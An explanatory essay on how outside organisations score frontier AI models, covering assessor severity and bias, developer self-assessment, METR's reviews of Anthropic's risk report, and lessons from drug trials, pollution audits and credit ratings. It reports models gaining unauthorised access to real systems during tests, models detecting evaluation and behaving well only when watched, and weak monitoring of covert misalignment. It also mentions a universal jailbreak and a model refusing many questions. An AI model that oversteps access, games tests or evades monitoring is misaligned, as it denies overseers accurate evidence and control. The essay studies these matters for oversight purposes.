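# Independence and calibration of third-party evaluators scoring frontier AI models

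## What an outside score of an AI system is

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. In the past few years, outside organisations have also begun to run their own tests on the models, grade the companies' safety practices, and sometimes judge how much danger a system poses. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that does this work and is neither the developer nor the developer's customer. Most of the work concerns "frontier" AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put the number of organisations in the field at a few dozen worldwide.

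Insurers, investors, lawmakers and business customers mostly cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they depend on someone else's score. But the evaluator may not be free to report what it found, or its scores may not mean the same thing as another evaluator's.

### What evaluators score

The simplest outside scores measure a model's performance on tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes one example, the safety index that the benchmarking firm launched in December 2026. The firm sends each model harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects, then counts how often it refuses the harmful ones and how often it answers the harmless ones. It needs both counts because a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on refusals.

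Other evaluators grade a company's safety practices, using policies, public records and survey answers as evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, gave nine developers overall grades from C+ down to F. Model tests cannot replace this kind of score, because a developer can have a well-behaved model but protect it poorly against theft. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

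A system's risk is the hardest thing to score. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, asked whether AI agents working inside AI companies might deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. METR organised its findings by means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would have the chance). Test results are part of the evidence for a judgement about risk, but somebody still has to argue from them to a conclusion.

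*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, warns against reading a test result as a risk judgement, as people often do. It says that assessing risk from test results requires detailed risk modelling, which means tracing how a measured ability, such as writing code, could lead to a real harm, such as an attack on a power grid. It also says the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify any system as safe.

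When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the public had a good measurement of what the model could do but no outside answer on whether it was safe to release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the Institute found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. After six hours of expert effort, the Institute also found a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but the Institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards.

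### Who does the scoring

"Assessor" here means any person, team or AI model that assigns a score. The developers themselves do more assessing than anyone else. They usually publish their results in a "system card", a report released with a new model, though NPR found that these can give little detail about how the developer reached its results.

The two main government testing institutes are the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that both institutes and a team from Microsoft tested GPT-5 before its release. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, so its team is not a third-party evaluator in the sense used here, however good its work is.

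The nonprofits include METR, which has also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote on its own models, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Philanthropic grants fund part of this work. *Canary*, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND, is funded by a large grant from the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED.

Commercial firms, including Artificial Analysis and the consulting firm Accenture, have joined them. Accenture's evaluators are to have employee-like access inside Anthropic. Another category is the makers of public indexes, such as the Future of Life Institute, who score many companies or models side by side for a general audience. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on another index, in which leading models differed widely in how they behave as autonomous agents and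 open-weight models (which anyone can download) did worst. The categories overlap, and Artificial Analysis belongs in two of them.

These organisations have no common method. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, noted in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors often differ in how they design their research and analyse the results, and attributed some of the inconsistency to a lack of technical standards. Scores from two assessors may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the systems.

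### The parts of a score

A simple sum helps to keep those reasons apart:

**published score = true quality + assessor severity + leaning towards this system + chance error**

True quality is what the score is meant to measure. Severity is an assessor's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others would on the same evidence. It enters the sum as a negative number for a harsh assessor and a positive number for a lenient one. Leaning is any further amount the assessor adds or subtracts for one particular system. Chance error covers everything else, such as which questions happened to come up, a tired reader, or a model that answers differently on a second try.

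The sum is a simple version of models that statisticians have long used for exams and medical ratings. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) applies one to an AI system, with terms for the system's state, the rater's severity and noise. The leaning term corresponds to what *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) calls a rater's "local bias" towards one subject. That paper treats a rater whose local biases vary widely as inconsistent.

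To see what each part can do, suppose two systems, Alder and Birch, have true qualities of 70 and 66 on a 100-point scale. Alder should rank first.

| Situation | Alder | Birch | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harsh assessor scores both | 70 − 8 = 62 | 66 − 8 = 58 | Alder |
| A harsh assessor scores Alder, a lenient one scores Birch | 70 − 8 = 62 | 66 + 2 = 68 | Birch |
| One harsh assessor scores both and leans towards Birch | 70 − 8 = 62 | 66 − 8 + 6 = 64 | Birch |
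| One harsh assessor scores both, with bad luck for Alder and good luck for Birch | 70 − 8 − 3 = 59 | 66 − 8 + 3 = 61 | Birch |

When one assessor scores both systems, the assessor's severity does not change their ranking. Severity still matters if there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 65, both systems should pass, but the harsh assessor's scores make both fail.

The parts of a score also respond to different remedies. Chance error shrinks as the assessor scores more material, because good and bad luck cancel. Severity and leaning do not shrink with more material, but adding assessors who lean in different directions can reduce the effect of leaning. If an assessor has scored only one system, nobody can tell from a low score alone whether the system is bad, the assessor is harsh, or the assessor is biased against that system.

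A firm that uses an AI agent to conduct video job interviews had a problem like the one in the second row of the table. Zhang and Esposito studied 2,611 of its recorded interviews, which human reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a stricter colleague joined and took roughly half of each batch. On the same batches, their scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), so the newcomer's scoring alone would have lowered the average by about 0.4. The raw scores levelled off, but after adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

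Whether severity counts as an error depends on how the score is used. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the usual formulas for two uses, ranking subjects and judging a subject's level. Both divide the true variation between subjects by that variation plus error. For ranking, the error includes only what shifts subjects relative to one another, which in the sum above means leaning and chance. For judging a subject's level, it also includes what shifts all subjects together, such as severity.

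Suppose the variance is 16 for true quality, 9 for leaning and chance together, and 25 for severity. A single assessor's ranking then gets 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64 out of 1, and their levels get 16/(16 + 9 + 25) = 0.32. If each system has a different assessor, the ranking also drops to 0.32, because differences in severity now affect some systems more than others.

A grader's severity is easy to overlook because correlation with human scores stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI models that graded school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human reference and the harshest scored 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores, which people commonly use to choose such graders, all fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

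Assessors who agree on the general level of scores aren't necessarily good ones, because they can still disagree about the ranking. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found less variation among AI graders than among human ones, but more disagreement about which writers were better. With two tasks and two graders, the ranking coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI. Both studies are about essays, so the numbers may well be different for AI safety scores, but the arithmetic is the same.

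### Validity, reliability and two senses of calibration

A score is valid if it measures what its publisher says it measures. The sum above has no term for validity, because "true quality" there means quality at whatever the test actually measures, which may not be what its title says. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index covers harms that nearly everybody condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. A high score on the index is decent evidence that a model refuses requests for help with weapons, but weak evidence about whether it will delete somebody's files while working unsupervised on a long task.

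Test conditions also raise doubts about validity. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to be sure results mean much outside the test setting. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being observed. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will score well every time the test is repeated.

Reliability is whether a second round of scoring would give the same result. (Zhang and Esposito use the word for how dependably the AI agent itself works.) When different assessors do the second round, the measure is inter-rater agreement, which is how closely their scores match beyond what chance would produce. The correction for chance matters because two assessors who each pass 90% of systems at random will still agree 82% of the time.

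Calibration means adjusting scores so that the same number means the same thing across assessors and systems. The AI Security Institute does this when it checks its automated graders against scores from human experts. The word can also mean that predictions match what later happens, as in weather forecasting, and "outcome calibration" refers to that sense here. If an evaluator gives each of ten systems a 20% chance of a serious incident within a year, about two of them should have one.

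Evaluators can be well calibrated to one another and still all be wrong about outcomes, so both are worth checking. Zhang and Esposito made a modest attempt to check outcomes by comparing the adjusted scores with customer complaints. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This supports the direction of the improvement but does not establish its size, since users may also have become less inclined to complain. There is no such record for the catastrophes that worry many AI evaluators most, because they have not happened.

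### Why independence is a separate problem

Independence is freedom from ties of money, selection, access or staff that could change what an evaluator finds or publishes. Even honest, independent evaluators may not produce comparable scores. The two reviewers in the interview study ended up 0.79 standard deviations apart because one was stricter, which doesn't require bias towards anyone.

An evaluator can also be perfectly consistent and still be captured by the developers that pay it. If it adds six points to every paying developer's score, repeating the scoring gives the same numbers, so its reliability looks excellent. If every developer on the list is a paying client, even the ranking is correct, but every score is six points too high. Comparing the scores with a second evaluator's would not reveal this if the second evaluator depended on the same clients for income and inflated their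 scores in the same way.

When only some developers are an evaluator's clients, favouring them raises their models' scores relative to other developers' models. Statistical analysis can sometimes detect this difference if several evaluators have scored the same systems, but it cannot show why the difference exists. An evaluator may score one company's models higher because of a contract, or because its staff know that company's tools better and get more out of them.

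An evaluator that loses its independence might also drop an awkward question or agree not to publish, and adjusting its scores for severity would not correct for either. Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks in partnership with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both release their own models, and its industry partners identified the harms that the first version of the index covers. The choice looks reasonable, and nothing suggests that anyone slanted it. But if a partner had steered the index away from a weak spot, every published number could still be accurate while the index left that weakness untested.

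## Whether developers can score their own systems

A developer that scores its own model is about the least independent assessor possible. It employs the testers, chooses the tests and makes money from the model if the results are good enough for a release. Developers still do most of the scoring, and some of it would be very hard for anyone else to do.

### The case against self-scoring

Developers who score their own systems have a conflict of interest, because a bad score can delay a launch, force the company to spend more on security or worry its investors. This can affect the score even if nobody lies. Testing a model for danger involves many close calls, such as whether a model that finished half of a dangerous task counts as able to do it, and people who hope to release the model may settle most of them in its favour. In the sum from the previous section, this is a leaning towards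 the developer's own system.

Choosing which results to publish can distort a score as much as generous marking does. Take Alder and Birch again, the invented systems with true qualities of 70 and 66. Suppose there are five equally good tests, each with a chance error whose standard deviation is 4 points. Both developers run all five tests and report accurate numbers, but Alder's developer publishes the average, which should be around 70, while Birch's publishes only the best result. The highest of five such results is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the system's true quality, so Birch can expect a published score of 66 + 1.16 × 4 = 70.6, slightly higher than Alder's even though Birch is the worse system.

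An outsider who picks the tests beforehand and reports all of them removes this problem. The AI Security Institute similarly argues that outside evaluators get part of their legitimacy from having no conflict of interest over which risks to test.

Even a developer that tries to score its own systems fairly will miss things. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots and "self-confirmation" as reasons for using outside evaluators. Anthropic disclosed a good example of a blind spot on July 30, 2026, when it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

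Anthropic had found the three incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August, while assembling records to share with METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found this incident itself, but probably wouldn't have found it that month if it hadn't been preparing records for METR.

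A developer can also interpret its own findings too favorably. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress on these break-ins. The letter attributed them to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals (goals the developer did not intend). Anthropic later walked back that explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

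When each company scores only its own models, different companies' models have different assessors. Some assessors may be stricter than others, which can change the ranking even if they are all honest.

### The case for self-scoring

The people who built a system know things about it that an outsider would need months to learn, including what went into its training, which tests it has already seen and where earlier versions went wrong. They also hold the records. After the fourth incident turned up, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no further cases as bad as the first four. It's hard to imagine an outside nonprofit doing that, although using Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour has an obvious weakness.

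Some tests require infrastructure and expertise that few organisations other than the major AI companies have. For this reason, OpenAI itself ran one such test on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it by doing the same. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for the recommendations it turned down.

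A developer can also test a model on any day of its training, whereas outsiders have to wait for access and then often work against a launch date. In the AI Security Institute's early plans, even the lightest automated testing took one to two weeks, including the report. The deepest testing, which included expert attacks on the model and trials with human volunteers, could take several weeks.

Developers also cite the need for secrecy. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended withholding details of how AI speeds up the company's research. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster, which would make the risks worse. That may be a good reason not to publish the details, but it is a weaker reason not to show them to an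 outsider, since Anthropic had shown METR much of the material in confidence. State evaluators may also have secret information about foreign weapons programmes or criminal groups that no AI company has.

Companies do sometimes give themselves worse ratings. A security blog's reading of Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also raised a risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. This counts in favour of Anthropic's honesty, but the company took eleven months to notice the gap, which counts somewhat against self-scoring.

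### Outside checks on inside work

The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work but can't replace it. It says outside assessors can confirm the developer's results by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, and supply skills the developer lacks.

This view is convenient for an association of AI companies because it leaves their own teams in charge, but it's also hard to dispute in a case like gpt-oss. However, the three jobs offer very different amounts of protection. An assessor who reruns a company's tests may discover a coding mistake or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt, and the Forum reports that replication often turns up such problems. Someone who only reads the methodology will miss them. Neither is likely to catch a company that has tested for the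 wrong danger, because both start from the company's list of tests. Outsiders need to use their own methods to catch that.

The Forum suggests that a limited confirmation may be enough for models far from any dangerous threshold, with more open-ended testing as they get close. That seems sensible, except that developers usually rely on their own tests to judge how far away a model is.

The AI Security Institute considers evaluation too immature to certify a system as safe. That limit applies to developers as well as outside evaluators, so it is little reason to leave the job to developers. They have better access, but they rely on the same young science, and nobody yet knows how to be sure that a test has revealed everything a model can do. The Institute expressed its view before February 2025, and tests have changed a great deal since, but METR came to a similar judgement about Anthropic's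 methods in October 2026.

### How one developer's self-assessment held up

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the best available test of self-scoring by a frontier developer, because METR compared parts of the public version with the unpublished version. The report covers several ways the company's models could cause a catastrophe, and METR reviewed the sections on two of them, automated research and misalignment.

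The automated research section covers how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

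In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

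In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The news outlet KSL reported that METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" how much development was accelerating.

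The public sentence was true if that indicator was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably assume Anthropic had some room to spare, when its own best guess was almost at the threshold and it wasn't sure which side it was on. The wording also happened to favour Anthropic, because crossing the threshold would have made its security plans due. None of this requires bad faith, and Anthropic gave METR the document that revealed the difference, but nobody could have spotted it from the public version alone.

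METR's number is also uncertain. It comes from a single indicator, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the test scores in METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's research pace fit a speed-up of only about 1.4. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. That statement doesn't establish whether it had crossed the threshold in July.

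METR had objected to an earlier self-assessment too. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. An updated review followed, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed there. The outside check therefore seems to have changed what Anthropic published, though only after the first version was out.

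The misalignment section covers the risk that a model could cause a disaster by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without getting caught), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone undetected. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude.

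In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers put much less weight on the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

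This disagreement about reasons matters because two assessors can give the same "low" rating today and have very different expectations for next year. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a stronger model trained in the same way might be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough, that reassurance will stop applying as models improve, and Anthropic is trying to improve them quickly.

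In both reviews, reviewers who had seen the private material accepted Anthropic's overall grade but found its supporting case weaker. Mowshowitz, who read only the public version, made a related complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic conceded some of his objections in the text but did not change its conclusions.

METR's agreement on the grades counts for something, but it shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal report, so they could not have caught anything Anthropic's staff left out. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that critics have also questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. All of this evidence comes from one company that volunteered for the scrutiny, and developers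 that refuse such reviews may well write worse reports.

### The evidence from drug trials

Medicine has far more data on what happens when a company has a stake in the result. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined the findings of papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

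| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |

If half of the independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. That is a substantial effect, but more than a third of the sponsored studies would still have unfavourable results.

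The standard checks on study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But Lundh and colleagues found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83). METR found something quite similar at Anthropic, where the private numbers were reasonable but the public wording made them sound more reassuring.

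One innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) got around this by looking at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, and trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. Heres and colleagues identified choices about doses, patients, statistics and wording as possible sources of the bias. An AI developer makes similar choices when it sets up a test.

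The direction of the effect in drug trials probably carries over to AI, at least for claims that a system is safe, but the 1.27 figure doesn't. Drug companies have to satisfy regulators and often have to register their trials in advance, while AI developers have mostly been free to choose their tests and drop the ones they dislike, so the effect in AI could be larger. But a drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective, while an AI company has mixed incentives. A high score for hacking ability is good advertising, but it can also mean the company has to add expensive safeguards.

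The Cochrane evidence is weakest on harms, which are what AI safety scores mostly measure. It includes only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval includes no effect. The review also compares sources of funding rather than who did the scoring. Outside researchers carry out many sponsored trials with the company's money, so the evidence is as much a reason for caution about paid evaluators as about developers that test themselves.

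### Scoring by a competitor

A rival developer might seem to solve several of these problems. It has the expertise and computing power that nonprofits often lack, and no reason to flatter the system. It would be tempted to score the system too low, but that bias at least differs from the developer's own.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

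Anthropic and OpenAI each found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved as well as its own models or better overall. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were much more willing to help with simulated misuse such as developing biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developers' instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

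In some of OpenAI's tests for false statements, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions and so made few errors. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often and got more wrong. Which company did better depends on how heavily refusals should be penalised relative to mistakes, and each developer has presumably trained its models according to its own view of this trade-off. A developer testing a competitor's models can therefore favour its own without intending to. OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

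The exercise is encouraging, but it was one pilot on models already on sale, so a bad result could not have stopped a release. Each company also knew that the other was testing its models at the same time. This may have kept both companies fair or made them reluctant to criticize each other, and the published results don't show which.

Competitors also have commercial disputes that an ordinary evaluator doesn't. WIRED reported in early August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, and the joint results came out a few weeks later. But either company can end an arrangement like this, and a company that expects a bad score has a good reason to do so.

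## Choosing and paying the evaluator

A developer that wants an outside score usually picks the evaluator, decides how much access to give it, and pays any fee. Factories that need a pollution audit and companies that need a credit rating often have the same arrangement. This arrangement gives the company under review several ways to influence its own score, some of which work even if everyone involved is honest.

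### The ties and how they bias a score

The most obvious tie between an evaluator and a developer is a fee. An evaluator that needs a developer's money has a reason to lean, settling close calls in that developer's favour. Disclosing the fee and its share of the evaluator's income warns readers of this. Requiring payment before anyone knows the result is a stronger rule, because the developer can't withhold the money over a bad score, though it can still hire a different evaluator next time. Credit rating agencies agreed to upfront payment in a 2008 deal with New York's attorney general, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

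The hope of repeat business can bias an evaluator even when its current fee is guaranteed. The evaluator also has an incentive to please more than one client, since a reputation for leniency attracts others. Appointing the evaluator for a fixed term that the developer can't extend or cut short would remove most of this pressure.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get a higher score without pressuring anyone. Suppose five honest evaluators differ in severity, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A developer that knows their records and hires the most lenient can expect a score about 1.16 × 4 = 4.6 points higher than a random choice would give, by the same arithmetic as publishing the best of five tests. An investigation of the evaluator would find nothing wrong, because it scored the model honestly. The fix is for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. Failing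 that, the developer could publish which evaluators it approached, which it dropped and why.

Free computing credits from a developer are a financial tie more specific to AI. Developers charge for model use by the token (a short chunk of text), and long tests of AI agents use a lot of tokens. A developer could cut off the credits after a bad report, which would hurt the evaluator most if it also used them for its own research. The evaluator could publish the value of the credits, agree on a fixed allowance before testing starts, and pay the normal price for anything unrelated to the evaluation.

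Anyone who owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in its models scoring well. An evaluator can require its staff to sell or declare such shares, but it may not know whether its donors own any, let alone whether its donors' donors do.

Job moves between evaluators and developers can also bias scores. Assessors who hope to work for a developer may be reluctant to score it harshly. Those who used to work there may be scoring a friend's work, or may be biased against the company if they left angry. Pay makes AI companies a strong draw. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described it as "skyrocketing" and a constraint on METR's own hiring. The standard rule is a cooling-off period, a minimum gap between working for a company and scoring it, or the reverse.

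Friendships are the hardest tie to regulate because they leave no written record. An evaluator can ask staff to declare them and remove people with close ties from the evaluation. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument from research on auditors that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If that's right, disclosure alerts readers to possible bias but doesn't help assessors correct it, because they won't notice it.

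### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on cutting several of these ties at once comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator.

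Gujarat's rules already included several of the usual safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors told Duflo and colleagues that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

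Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system for two years, 2009 and 2010. For the other, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
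- Staff from engineering colleges, who never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' numbers with independent ones in both groups.

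| Auditors' reports compared with re-checks | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings that auditors put within the legal limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that re-checkers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

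The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The dust readings show that some false reporting continued, but the drop is remarkably large for a change in who chooses and pays the evaluator.

The improvement came from the new rules rather than from better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules than when the plant had hired it. This is probably the most important finding for AI, because defenders of an evaluator often vouch for the integrity of its staff, and integrity may not be enough.

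Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference in average pollution, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

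The plants had good reason to care about an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters and, in the year before the study, had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. An AI developer with a bad safety score usually risks embarrassment rather than such penalties, so truthful scores might change its behaviour much less.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonuses began, which is some evidence that the bonuses mattered by themselves. But every auditor in the scheme got the bonus terms at once, so that comparison is not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also think the reforms depend on each other. For example, if auditors were paid centrally but not assigned to plants, plants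 could still shop for a lenient one.

Random assignment would be one of the harder parts of this to transfer to AI, because it needs a supply of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of firms taking standard measurements. A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate frontier AI, but only two or three may be good at some kinds of test. Choosing among them at random would still be better than letting the developer pick, at least for routine tests.

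Re-checks would work very well for AI evaluations when the score comes from a fixed set of tasks, since a second team can run the same tasks on the same version of the model. If a re-checker examines a random 20% of evaluations, an evaluator that biases ten of them has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Re-checks would work less well for judgements about overall risk, because nobody can measure that risk directly. Paying risk reviewers to match the re-checkers might just teach the two groups to agree with each other.

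### Credit ratings when the rated company pays

Credit ratings are the usual comparison, because the company that issues a bond normally pays the agency that rates it. There is less evidence on ratings than there is from Gujarat, and none of it comes from a randomised experiment. Duflo and colleagues summarise two papers from 2011.

Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at one rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of debt that became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis. A business-oriented team issued the ratings, and a surveillance team monitored them afterwards. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. This rare case of outcome calibration in a ratings business favours the team less involved in sales.

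Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Innocent causes, such as different methods or better information from the company, could also produce a gap between the agencies, but they less easily explain why the gap would grow with the amount of business at stake.

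For AI, the first result supports separating the people who score a model from those who sell the evaluation service, which a commercial evaluator could do now. The second suggests having someone other than the developer, perhaps insurers or large business customers, pay for a second score of the same model. Those buyers want to know about problems, but their evaluator would still need the developer's cooperation to test unreleased models.

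### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR takes no fees from AI companies. Its money comes from donations by foundations, pooled funds and individuals, and a small amount from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. It raised $71 million in new commitments over about six months in 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

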